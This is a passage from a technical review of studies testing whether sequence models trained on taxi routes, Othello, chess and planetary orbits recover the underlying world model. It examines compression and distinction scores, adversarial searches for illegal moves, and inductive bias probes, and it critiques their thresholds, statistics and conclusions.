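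The detour results are open to the same objection as the distinction results. After a detour, the route so far is no longer the start of any shortest path, so the training data don't determine what should come next, and a perfect predictor of the data could output anything. Still, a network that worked out the shortest route from the car's current position could handle a detour. The collapse in performance shows that the shortest-path network doesn't work this way, but not that it learned its data badly.

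A similar objection applies to the score of the Othello network trained on championship games. The pairs of move sequences in the test come from random games, many of which contain openings that no champion would play. A compression score of 0.00 on such boards is weak evidence of how the network handles the positions it trained on.

### The threshold, the prefixes and the weighting of states

The acceptance threshold of 0.01 is an arbitrary choice, and the compression score depends heavily on it. Vafa and colleagues tried four thresholds in a separate run:

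| Threshold | Random walks: compression | Random walks: recall | Shortest paths: compression | Shortest paths: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.29 |

Lowering the threshold improves compression until illegal turns also count as allowed and the random-walk network's recall drops sharply. No threshold in the table gives either network a perfect score on both measures. Vafa and colleagues conclude that their results are stable.

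The conclusion that neither network recovers the map is stable, but the size of the failure depends on the rule for accepting tokens. At a threshold of 0.0001, the random-walk network scores 0.79 on compression, much closer to recovery than the 0.50 in the main results, and 0.97 on recall. Accepting the most likely tokens until they add up to 99.9% of the probability gives similar scores of 0.73 on compression and 1.00 on recall. The test is so sensitive because a single mismatch anywhere in the sampled continuations fails the pair. If one legal turn has a probability of 0.011 after one prefix and 0.009 after the other, the pair can score zero.

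Another worry is that the test's random backward walks produce strange prefixes, few of which resemble a sensible taxi ride. Vafa and colleagues address this in their main text by using only prefixes whose tokens all pass the threshold, although their appendix on sampling doesn't repeat this condition when it describes the walks. The condition excludes prefixes that the network would never have produced. But an imperfect shortest-path network may allow some prefixes that aren't shortest paths, and the argument that a perfect predictor would pass no longer applies to those.

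The equal weighting of states probably matters more. The test draws the current intersection and the destination independently, so they are often far apart. A random walk tends to stay near its starting point, so the random-walk network's training data will contain few rides between distant intersections. This also explains why about 20% of its routes between random pairs of intersections are illegal, compared with about 1% on ordinary test rides. A compression score weighted by how often states occur in training would probably be higher than 0.50.

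Equal weighting is appropriate for testing whether the predictions fit a single map, because a rule for tracking the car works as well for rare destinations as for common ones. Someone choosing a navigation tool, however, would reasonably give common rides more weight.

### The need for a known automaton

The tests also require the true system to be a finite automaton and the tester to have a complete description of it. Without the description, a tester can't find prefixes that lead to the same state or compute the true boundary. Vafa and colleagues call this their main limitation. They expect the ideas behind compression and distinction to carry over to more complicated or unknown systems, but leave that to future work.

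Systems with real randomness are harder to test. In a record of daily weather, for example, rain or sunshine can follow any sequence of days. Every continuation is legal from every state, so all the boundaries are empty. The states differ only in how likely each continuation is, so a test would have to compare probabilities instead of sets of legal sequences. It would no longer need an acceptance threshold, but the tester would have to decide how large a difference in probability counts as an inconsistency.

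### Searching for illegal moves

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* tests only for soundness, meaning the model never chooses an illegal token after a legal prefix. This avoids both the threshold and the restriction to finite automata. A single counterexample disproves soundness, and the paper treats finding one as a search problem.

The choice of soundness over recovery rests partly on a theorem E. M. Gold proved in 1967. Gold considered a learner that receives legal sequences one at a time and guesses the full set of legal sequences after each. He proved that no learner can always settle on the right set if the candidates include every finite set and at least one infinite set, as they do when any finite automaton is possible. After any number of examples, the true set might contain only those examples or many more, and the learner never receives an illegal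 sequence that would show its guess is too large. Generating legal sequences is easier than identifying the full set. In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved that, for any countable list of infinite candidate sets, a learner can eventually produce only legal sequences it has not seen. The chess study cites their result as a sign that soundness is at least possible.

However, Gold's theorem doesn't explain the taxi networks' failures. Each intersection has its own token, so a learner can count them, and only finitely many street maps are possible with 4,580 intersections. A learner can identify the right map from a finite list, in Gold's sense, if every legal sequence eventually appears in the training data. Unlike shortest paths, random walks satisfy this condition up to their maximum length.

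The study trained 24 networks with GPT-2's architecture and 86 million parameters, using six sets of chess games and four training objectives. Three sets contain 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random games. The other three contain 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games played by the chess engine Stockfish against other engines, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The study left out games of more than 150 moves, counting each player's moves separately.

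In each test game, the network plays Black and always makes its top move, while an adversary plays White and makes only legal moves. The strongest adversary works as follows:

1. List all of White's legal moves.
2. For each one, add the move to the game so far and run the network to get its probabilities for Black's reply.
3. Find the illegal reply with the highest probability.
4. Play the move for which that probability is greatest.

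The attack succeeds if, at any point before the game ends, the network's top reply is an illegal move or an end token. The study ran each attack from 1,000 different ten-move openings from the network's training data, and compared this adversary with weaker ones. One plays the legal move to which the network assigns the lowest probability, as in the harsher version of the taxi detours.

The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against two networks trained by ordinary next-token prediction. Both play legal moves more than 99.8% of the time on unseen games. In the last column, 60 random moves replace the opening from the training data.

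| Adversary's choice of move | 10 million random games | 16 million Lichess games | Lichess, after 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely to provoke an illegal reply | 97% | about 39% | 86% |
| Least likely according to the network | 52% | about 7% | 37% |
| Random | 67% | 11% | 50% |
| Most likely according to the network | 17% | 29% | 35% |

None of the 24 networks is sound. The study repeated the experiment with 24 networks that use the newer Llama architecture and found the same general pattern.

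The Lichess network looks much sounder than the one trained on random games, the reverse of the pattern in Manhattan and Othello. The last column shows that every adversary succeeds more often after 60 random moves than from familiar openings, and the strongest succeeds 86% of the time instead of about 39%. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* attributes the Lichess network's apparent soundness to a strong bias towards the kinds of games it trained on.

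The training-distribution objection has less force here than against distinction recall. A network that has learned to predict only good moves gives bad ones a low probability, but its top move should still be legal, so the test doesn't penalise faithful learning in ordinary games. The Lichess data give little guidance in positions that never arise between human players, so the network's failures there are easier to excuse.

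The test more clearly penalises faithful learning in the case of end tokens. About 70% of the Lichess games end before the rules require it, usually because someone resigns. When the adversary plays the legal moves that the network rates most likely, the network wrongly ends the game in 21% of cases and makes an illegal move in only 3%. A network that predicted resignations correctly would also fail in this way.

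Neither explanation applies to the network trained on 10 million random games. Its training games all ended according to the rules, and any legal move can occur in a random game, so a perfect predictor would never rank an illegal move as most likely. The strongest adversary still succeeded 97% of the time, after an average of 52 moves beyond the opening, well before the 150-move limit. About half of the failures were illegal moves and half were premature endings. Together with the random-walk network's compression score, this result is strong evidence that networks can reach near-perfect next-token scores and still have large gaps in the rules they follow.

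### What the search gives up

Without the threshold, each success is a definite counterexample. But the search can't detect a network that wrongly rules out legal moves, or one that treats two routes to the same position differently if its top move is legal in both cases.

A failed attack is also much weaker evidence than a successful one, because a better search might have succeeded. In the chess experiments, the adversary that plays the least likely moves succeeded about half as often as the strongest adversary against the network trained on random games. The Othello network trained on random games survived this weaker kind of attack, with 97% of games legal even when the tester replaced half its moves, but the chess results make that less reassuring.

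The success rates also depend on how long the games last, so a network can make fewer mistakes per move and still fail more of these tests. On the Lichess data, the study trained a second network to spread its probability evenly over all legal moves. This network plays legal moves 99.98% of the time on unseen games, compared with 99.85% for the ordinary network, yet a random opponent gets it to break the rules in 91% of games, compared with 11%. The likely reason is that its games last longer. The ordinary network imitates people who are trying to win, so it soon checkmates a random opponent, and its games last about 50 moves after the opening. The second network doesn't favour good moves, and its games last about 132. Many of them run past 150 moves, a length that never occurs in the training data and at which the networks suddenly become very unreliable.

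## How does an inductive test work, and what has it found in simple domains?

Suppose a learner sees 0/1 labels for 100 of the 14,411 legal ten-token walks on the five-position line and has to guess the rest. Exactly half of the complete labellings that agree with those 100 give a 1 to any particular unseen walk. So, averaged over all these labellings, every learner is right about unseen walks half the time. This is a simple case of the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in 1996.

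A learner can do better than a coin flip only if its inductive bias favours some labellings over others. A network that has learned the structure of the line should favour the 32 labellings that depend only on the walker's position. Vafa and colleagues designed their inductive bias probe to detect this bias.

### The steps of the probe

The probe starts from a pre-trained network, which here means one that has already learned to predict next tokens in the domain. If the domain has finitely many states, the tester proceeds as follows:

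1. Give each state a label of 0 or 1 at random, so that all sequences leading to the same state share a label.
2. Draw 100 sequences and attach their labels. This small dataset defines a new task.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pre-trained network on the dataset.
4. Record the label that this copy predicts for each sequence in a large held-out set.
5. Repeat with new random labels until there are 100 datasets and 100 fine-tuned copies.
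6. Draw 2,000 of the held-out sequences and compare the predictions for pairs of them across all the copies.

The tester checks whether the copies treat sequences in the same state alike and sequences in different states differently. The tester does not mark the predictions as right or wrong, because there may be no correct answer. If none of the examples comes from position 4, for instance, either label there is consistent with the world model.

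For the probe, the tester has to know which sequences share a state. Unlike the transductive tests, though, the probe doesn't require a list of legal continuations, so the true system doesn't have to be a finite automaton.

### R-IB and D-IB

Let $\phi(x)$ be the state that sequence $x$ leads to, and let $\hat m_D(x)$ be the label predicted by the copy fine-tuned on dataset $D$. The probe has two scores. The inductive bias towards respecting state, or R-IB, is the rate at which a copy gives two sequences the same label when they lead to the same state:

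$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr\big[\hat m_D(X) = \hat m_D(X') \mid \phi(X) = \phi(X')\big].$$

The inductive bias towards distinguishing state, or D-IB, is the rate at which it gives them different labels when they lead to different states:

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - \Pr\big[\hat m_D(X) = \hat m_D(X') \mid \phi(X) \neq \phi(X')\big].$$

Both probabilities are averages over pairs of sequences and over datasets. A small case with three inputs and four fine-tuned copies shows the arithmetic:

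| Input | State | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | first | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b | first | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| c | second | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Inputs a and b lead to the same state and agree in three of the four copies, so R-IB is 3/4. A perfect learner would score 1. Input c leads to a different state. It agrees with a in three copies and with b in two, so the average agreement is 5/8 and D-IB is 3/8. A perfect learner would have a D-IB of about 1/2, because two states with random labels get the same label half the time. Four copies are far too few to distinguish 3/8 from 1/2, which is one reason to fine-tune a hundred copies.

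Neither score means much alone. A learner that answers 0 to everything has a perfect R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of 0. A learner that flips a coin for every input has a D-IB of 1/2, the same as a perfect learner's, but an R-IB of only 1/2.

### The published scale

Raw R-IB scores run from 1/2 for coin-flipping to 1, while raw D-IB scores run from 0 to about 1/2. Vafa and colleagues rescale both to make them easier to read. The caption of their main table defines 1 as perfect and 0 as the score of an uninformative model. A sentence in their appendix reverses this, with 0 as perfect and 1 as random guessing, but then describes large values as better. The scores below follow the caption because it is consistent with the rest of the paper.

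The paper doesn't give the rescaling formulas. The simplest ones that fit the caption are $2\,\text{R-IB} - 1$ and $2\,\text{D-IB}$, which would turn the small case's scores of 3/4 and 3/8 into 0.50 and 0.75.

On this scale the coin-flipper scores 0 and 1, and the learner with a constant answer scores 1 and 0. The two scores add up to 1 in both cases, whereas a perfect learner's add up to 2. A useful summary is therefore the margin,

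$$\text{margin} = \text{R-IB} + \text{D-IB} - 1,$$

which is 0 for either of the uninformative learners and 1 for a perfect one. It measures how much more a network's predictions agree within states than across them. Vafa and colleagues don't report the margin, but it follows directly from their scores.

### The general form

If states are continuous, like the positions and velocities of planets, two inputs almost never share a state exactly, and the outputs may be numbers instead of labels. The general probe replaces "same state" with degrees of similarity. The tester first chooses a set $\mathcal{G}$ of admissible functions from states to outputs, for example only those that vary smoothly, and draws the synthetic datasets from it. The extrapolative predictability of two inputs is

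$$\hat I(x, x') = -\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \mathbb{E}_D\big[\ell\big(h(\hat m_D(x)), \hat m_D(x')\big)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is a loss function that penalises wrong guesses and $\mathcal{H}$ is a set of simple functions for guessing one prediction from the other. The value is high if the network's output for $x$ makes its output for $x'$ easy to guess across all the datasets.

Some pairs should be more predictable than others even for a perfect learner, so the tester needs a standard of comparison. This comes from an oracle, a learner that receives the true states and fits the best function in $\mathcal{G}$ to each dataset. Its predictability $I^*(x, x')$ comes from the same formula. The tester then groups pairs of inputs by their oracle value and averages the network's values in each group:

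$$\text{IB}(\underline{s}, \overline{s}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat I(X, X') \mid \underline{s} \le I^*(X, X') \le \overline{s}\big].$$

Plotting these averages against the oracle's values gives a calibration curve. The curve follows the 45-degree line if the network extrapolates like the oracle. A flat curve means the network's extrapolations are unrelated to how similar the states are.

When labels are 0 or 1, all functions are admissible and $h$ is fixed as the identity, predictability is the negative of the share of copies that give two inputs different outputs. The curve then has only two points. In the small case, a and b should have a predictability of 0 but have −1/4, while pairs from different states should average −1/2 but average −3/8. These values restate the raw R-IB and D-IB as distances from agreement.

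### Results on the line

Vafa and colleagues tested five kinds of network. The recurrent network (RNN) and the LSTM read one token at a time and update a memory of fixed size. Mamba and Mamba-2 are newer designs that also keep a running memory. The transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and most chatbots, looks back over all the earlier tokens at each step. For comparison, Vafa and colleagues also trained networks from random initial weights on the same small datasets.

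The table gives each score for the untrained network first and the pre-trained one second. The line has five positions.

| Network | Line: R-IB | Line: D-IB | Line: margin | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB | Othello: margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.10 → 0.38 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 | 0.22 → 0.43 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.17 → 0.70 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 | 0.12 → 0.17 |
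| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.01 → 0.16 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 | 0.55 → 0.33 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.03 → 0.44 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 | 0.23 → 0.41 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.03 → 0.48 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 | 0.36 → 0.35 |

On the line, pre-training raises the margin for every architecture. The networks evidently learn something about position from next-token prediction that carries over to new tasks, and the LSTM learns quite a lot. All five pre-trained networks score 100% on the next-token test, but their margins range from 0.16 to 0.70.

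The transformer comes last, which may be because of how it handles sequence length. Experiments in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) indicate that transformers tend to learn separate solutions for different sequence lengths, whereas recurrent networks share one across lengths. The walks in the probe range from 1 to 100 tokens, so if a transformer handles each length separately, a label it learned from 20-token walks to position 3 may not carry over to 60-token walks that end there.

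Vafa and colleagues also varied the number of positions from two to five, with a separate network for each. The scores are high for two positions and fall as the line grows. With two positions, the network hardly needs a map, because the last token other than "stay" determines the position, but on longer lines it has to count.

### Results on Othello

Pre-training helps less in Othello. It clearly improves the margin of the RNN and Mamba, barely changes the LSTM's and Mamba-2's, and lowers the transformer's. The transformer's R-IB is 0.703 with pre-training and 0.708 without it, a difference well within the standard errors. Its D-IB falls from 0.843 without pre-training to 0.624 with it. So the pre-trained transformer is no better than one without pre-training at treating identical boards alike, and is more likely to give different boards the same label, although 99.9% of its top moves are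 legal.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks do worse on Othello than on the line and don't use the board as an inductive bias. The first conclusion holds for D-IB, but R-IB is higher on Othello for four of the five pre-trained networks. The second is too strong, because every margin is above zero. The main puzzle is why an untrained transformer has the highest margin.

A shortcut may be part of the answer. Two games can reach the same board only by filling the same squares, so they must be reorderings of the same moves. In randomly drawn games, two prefixes with the same moves in different orders also almost always give the same board. A learner that registered only which squares the players had filled, and ignored which discs had flipped, would therefore seem to track the board.

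Vafa and colleagues recognised this problem and designed a control. They picked a board that many ten-move openings reach and took every legal reordering of those moves, which gave 210 openings. These openings fill the same squares but end on different boards, because the order of the moves affects which discs flip.

The control seems incomplete, though, because a learner could tell most pairs of test inputs apart by counting moves. The inputs include all 2,100 prefixes of the 210 openings, and nine out of ten random pairs differ in length. Only pairs with the same squares filled but different boards reveal the shortcut, and the published D-IB averages them with all the others.

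Repeated prefixes are another possible problem. Othello has only four possible first moves, so many of the short prefixes must be identical. If the scoring counts pairs of identical prefixes, any fixed network will make the same predictions for both, which raises R-IB even if the network has learned nothing about the board. Either effect could inflate an untrained network's score. Randomly initialized transformers also have systematic preferences, which partly survive training, according to *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026).

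### Do the scores predict transfer?

If the probe measures something useful, networks that score well on it should also learn ordinary new tasks well. Vafa and colleagues checked this with three tasks that depend only on the Othello board: whether black or white has more discs, whether black has more discs in the top or bottom half, and whether black has more discs along the edge.

Pre-training helped every architecture on every task. The transformer's accuracy rose from 75% to 96% on the first task, from 86% to 97% on the second and from 97% to 99.6% on the third. These gains are hard to reconcile with the probe's results, which indicated that pre-training made the transformer's inductive bias worse.

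Vafa and colleagues nevertheless report strong correlations between probe scores and transfer, with magnitudes between 0.46 and 0.97. They combine each network's two scores into the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and report the correlations without their signs. Computed from the published scores, the correlations with accuracy are −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96 for the three tasks. The magnitudes match the reported ones almost exactly, but the negative signs mean that networks with better ratios transferred worse.

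Much of the correlation is due to the untrained RNN. It behaves almost as if it were flipping a coin, with a D-IB of 0.990, so its ratio is about 23, while no other network's exceeds 5. It also has the lowest accuracy on the edge task, 82%. Without it, the correlation on that task shrinks from −0.96 to −0.43.

Other summaries of the same data are more favorable to the probe. R-IB alone has a correlation of +0.77 with accuracy on the edge task. The margin has a correlation of +0.32 with accuracy on that task, but its correlations with accuracy on the other two tasks are close to zero. With only ten networks, half of them untrained, none of these numbers is strong evidence, and the claim that the probe predicts transfer remains unproven.

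Gupta and Leslie (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, provide somewhat better evidence for the underlying idea. They trained transformers on Rubik's Cubes, some with an extra objective of predicting the cube's state, and then trained them further by reinforcement learning. With the same amount of fine-tuning data, the networks whose activations gave the most accurate readout of the cube's state improved most. This links the quality of a world model to later learning, but the study measured that quality from the networks' activations, not with the inductive bias probe.

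### Next-token partitions

Vafa and colleagues hypothesized that networks trained to predict legal next tokens have inductive biases towards a coarser grouping of states rather than the full state. This grouping, called the next-token partition, puts states together if they have the same set of legal next tokens. The five-position line has three groups: position 1, positions 2 to 4, and position 5. In Othello, two boards belong to the same group if they allow the same moves.

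They test the hypothesis by splitting D-IB into two parts, one for pairs of different states with the same legal next tokens and one for pairs whose legal next tokens differ. If the hypothesis is right, networks should confuse states more often when their legal next tokens are the same. The table shows the scores converted to agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, and includes R-IB for comparison.

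| Pre-trained network | Line: same state | Line: same tokens only | Line: different tokens | Othello: same state | Othello: same tokens only | Othello: different tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
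| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.31 |

A network that tracked the state perfectly would have 1, 0 and 0. If it tracked only the next-token partition, its first two numbers would be equal. The real networks fall between these patterns. Agreement is always higher for states that share their legal tokens than for states that don't, and Vafa and colleagues find this gap statistically significant for every network. But agreement is higher still within a single state, so the networks track more than the partition, particularly on the line, where the LSTM almost never confuses the middle positions.

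Similarity between states could produce the same gap. Positions 2, 3 and 4 share their legal tokens, but they are also close together, at an average of 1.3 steps apart, compared with 2.3 steps for pairs whose legal tokens differ. A network that represents position slightly imprecisely would confuse neighbours most, so it would show the same gap even if legal tokens had no effect. Boards that allow the same moves probably resemble each other in other ways too. The table of split scores covers only pre-trained networks, so it doesn't show whether an untrained one would have a similar gap.

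The partition also can't explain the whole decline on the line. With two or three positions, each position has its own set of legal tokens, so the partition matches the true states, and any drop from two positions to three must have another cause.

In a second experiment, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned Othello networks to output the board itself. The predicted boards often had wrong squares, several in one example, but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. This fits the hypothesis well, although some matches would arise by chance because many discs don't affect which moves are legal next.

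The best support comes from a study of the training process. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, traced why a transformer trained on Othello learns about each square. They split the gradient, the signal that adjusts the network's weights in training, into three parts:

- The *direct* part comes from the prediction of the very next move.
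- The *pre-cached* part comes from later predictions that look back at what the network computed at this move.
- The *shared* part arises because the network uses the same weights at every move, so whatever it learns for one move also affects the others.

The direct part pushed the network towards representing squares that affect the next legal moves. For squares that don't, its effect was indistinguishable from zero, but the other two parts still pushed the network towards representing them. The network therefore learned the irrelevant squares too, but less well, which would account for the intermediate numbers in the table. On the line, telling position 2 from position 3 doesn't help a network predict the next token, but it might help with a prediction two steps later.

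### Does fine-tuning hide what the network knows?

A low score might mean that fine-tuning damaged the network, or that the network has a good world model that fine-tuning doesn't use. Vafa and colleagues can reply that they define a foundation model as a learner, so fine-tuning is part of what they are testing. A low score then shows that a network fine-tuned in this way doesn't extrapolate by state, but not that it had no world model beforehand.

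*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) provides direct evidence on both possibilities. Yang and Park trained 278 transformers that differed only in their random seeds, which fix the initial weights and the order of the data. The data were geometric statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two cities, with each city identified only by a code. They then fine-tuned every network on a new task, finding the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test examples mixed the two groups.

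All the networks' losses on the original data fell within a 5% band, but their accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Most fitted the unmixed version well, with a median accuracy of 0.89, regardless of their accuracy on the mixed version.

Some of these results support the worry that fine-tuning damages a network's internal representation. The networks whose weights changed most during fine-tuning tended to generalise worst. Yang and Park concluded that ordinary fine-tuning lets a network with a poor map fit the examples by reshaping its internal representation of the cities. When they penalised such reshaping, networks with poor maps could no longer fit even the unmixed task, while networks with good maps learned it and generalised.

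But the same study suggests that damage doesn't explain poor results in general. In a separate version of the set-up, Yang and Park gave the network each city's true coordinates throughout training. Ordinary fine-tuning then reached 0.90 on the mixed test, compared with 0.17 without the coordinates. So fine-tuning can use a good map when the network has one, and the poor results mostly came from what the networks had learned earlier.

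Their attempt to transfer the ability between networks is a good argument for inductive tests in general, because it shows that two networks can agree closely on next tokens and still extrapolate very differently. When a weak network learned to imitate a strong one's next-token predictions, its accuracy on the mixed test stayed at about 0.07. When it learned to copy the strong network's internal representation instead, accuracy rose to about 0.28.

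Fine-tuning can also fail to make use of a map the network already has. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) used a transformer trained on seven geometric tasks, whose activations contained a readable world map. The study added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the network on statements about them. After fine-tuning on angles, the network could use the new cities in the other tasks too, but after fine-tuning on distances, it could use them only for distances. Fine-tuning on distances together with a second task often gave worse results than fine-tuning on the second task alone, and the new cities ended up away from the rest of the map. The experiment shows that the result of fine-tuning can depend heavily on the task, but it bears on the probe only indirectly, because it added new places to a map, whereas the probe tests new functions of existing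 states.

Fine-tuning can also cause the opposite error by creating structure that wasn't there before. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) reports that language models partially recovered world models after fine-tuning on carefully chosen planning data. The probe has some protection against this error because the untrained networks go through the same fine-tuning.

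### Are random labels a fair task?

Random labels for Othello boards don't favour any particular feature of the state. A natural task like counting discs might have a shortcut that bypasses most of the board, but across many random labellings, only using the full state works every time. However, nobody needs a function that labels boards at random, and a network might do badly on such tasks but well on the ones people care about.

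Training on meaningless labels can also bring out real structure. *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias* (2026) trained GPT-2 on small photographs with random labels. The language-pretrained network still came to group the photographs by what they showed, to a much greater extent than a network trained from scratch. The labels were random for each photograph rather than for each state, but the result makes it harder to dismiss random labels as uninformative.

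A better reason to doubt the Othello scores is that random labels penalise sensible guesses. Someone who knows that a board has the label 1 might reasonably guess 1 for a board that differs by a single disc. Also, 100 examples can cover at most 100 boards, and a learner that could identify every board perfectly might give the same default label to all the others. It would fully respect the state but still get a low D-IB, because a D-IB of 1 requires the labels for those other boards to vary independently.

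This problem largely doesn't affect the line, because 100 examples cover its five positions many times over. The line results are therefore better evidence than the Othello results that networks with perfect next-token scores can have a weak bias towards the true states. For Othello, a tester could address the problem with the general form of the probe, by restricting the admissible functions to those that give similar boards similar outputs. However, Vafa and colleagues allowed every function in both domains.

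Another option is to train the network to output the state itself. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) is a benchmark of 10 million games in which networks must reconstruct the chessboard exactly from the moves. This avoids arbitrary labels, but the networks are given the correct boards during training. The benchmark therefore compares what different architectures can learn with that supervision, rather than testing what they learn from next-token prediction.

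### How much the settings matter

Vafa and colleagues repeated the Othello probe with different numbers of examples. With 10 examples, the pre-trained transformer scores 0.86 on R-IB and 0.36 on D-IB. With 500, it scores 0.58 and 0.85. Since R-IB falls and D-IB rises as examples are added, neither score is meaningful without the size of the dataset. The transformer's margin is steadier but still rises from 0.23 to 0.43. The rise in D-IB is consistent with the networks giving a default label to boards without examples.

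The transformer's margin depends less on the number of fine-tuning steps, staying between 0.33 and 0.36 from 10 steps to 500. The LSTM's margin falls from 0.32 to 0.17 and Mamba's from 0.51 to 0.39, mostly in the first 50 steps, so fine-tuning may erase some of what these two networks had learned. These checks cover only pre-trained networks playing Othello, and they don't vary the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights.

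The random seed used in pre-training could matter at least as much. The published scores appear to come from one pre-trained network per architecture, and Yang and Park found a sevenfold spread among networks that differed only in their seeds. Changing the fine-tuning seed made much less difference for most of their networks, so fine-tuning more copies of the same network would not reveal this variation. The LSTM's lead on the line is large enough that it may well hold with new seeds, but the ranking of the other architectures is less certain. No independent group appears to have replicated the scores.

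## Did the planetary-orbit model miss Newton's law, or was the test unfair?

Vafa and colleagues also ran their probe on planetary orbits, where the state is continuous and the candidate world model is Newton's mechanics. Kepler could predict where a planet would be without any concept of force. The experiment tests whether a network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did also extrapolates in line with Newton's laws.

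### The orbit experiment

The training data come from 10 million simulated solar systems. Each has one star of 0.5 to 5 solar masses and up to ten planets, whose masses range from a ten-millionth to a thousandth of the Sun's. The orbits' semi-major axes (half the length of each ellipse) range from 0.3 to 42 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun). The planets are too light to affect each other much, so the simulation leaves out the forces between them.

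Each sequence lists the x and y coordinates of the bodies at regular intervals, one week in half of the sequences and six months in the other half. Vafa and colleagues divided each axis between −50 and 50 AU into 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 AU (2 million kilometres) wide, and gave every bin its own token. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens. They had also tried entering the coordinates as plain numbers, but the bins worked better.

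The network predicts orbits in new solar systems very accurately. Its predictions account for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions (R² above 0.9999). Its mean squared error one step ahead is about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeats the planet's last position. A hundred steps ahead, it is about 1,000 times smaller.

Vafa and colleagues then tested for Newton's mechanics in three ways. For the probe, they described a planet's state by six numbers: two masses, two coordinates of relative position and two components of relative velocity. The labels in each small dataset were a random linear function of this state. The network's calibration curve was far from the 45-degree line that marks agreement with the oracle. The fine-tuned copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

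The next test used Newton's law of gravity directly. The force on a planet of mass $m$ at distance $r$ from a star of mass $M$ points towards the star and has the size

$$F = \frac{GmM}{r^2},$$

where $G$ is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on the eight planets of our own solar system, with the correct force vector at 1% of the points, and compared its predictions at the other points with the true forces. The predictions were poor.

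Finally, they fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the force in a larger set of 10,000 solar systems, and applied symbolic regression to its predictions. Symbolic regression searches combinations of simple functions for a formula that fits the data. Here the formula could use the distance and the two masses. They ran the search on each of five samples, which they call galaxies, and got five different formulas. The last column of the table describes how each formula behaves over the simulated range, with masses in solar masses.

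| Sample | Formula, up to a constant factor | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+M}$ | Apart from the sine term, grows with distance and shrinks with the star's mass |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19m))$ | Constant to within four parts in a million |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m))$ | A 1% change in the planet's mass can move it across its whole range |
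| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m)$ | Goes up and down with distance, once every 6.3 AU, and a 1% change in the planet's mass can also move it across its whole range |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{M}))$ | Depends only on the star's mass |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three of them don't contain the distance at all.

### One network, five formulas

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But according to their appendix, all five formulas describe the predictions of the same fine-tuned network, and each "galaxy" is a random draw of 1,000 points from the same test set. A single function is unlikely to follow five different laws on five random samples from one pool. More likely, the predictions follow no simple formula, and the search for a formula fits the noise differently each time.

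When Vafa and colleagues applied the search to an oracle's predictions, it found Newton's law in all five samples, so the search isn't at fault, but the task they gave the network may be. They didn't rescale the forces in this test, and the largest force is about two billion times the smallest across the simulated ranges of mass and distance. Fine-tuning minimised the squared error, which depends almost entirely on a few heavy planets close to their stars, so it did very little to make the network accurate on the rest. The oracle avoids this problem because it only averages the known forces of the two most similar states in the training set.

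### A planet's own mass leaves no trace in its orbit

A more basic objection is that nobody could work out these forces from the positions. A planet's acceleration is the force on it divided by its mass:

$$\frac{F}{m} = \frac{GM}{r^2}.$$

A planet's mass doesn't affect its orbit, because the mass cancels out of the equation of motion. If the lightest and heaviest simulated planets started from the same point at the same velocity, they would follow exactly the same orbit, although the force on the heavier one would be 10,000 times as large. The star's mass does affect the orbit, and an observer can compute it from the orbit's size and period. But the planet's mass accounts for about 65% of the variation in the logarithm of the force across the simulated systems, so a learner given only positions lacks most of the information it would need to predict the force.

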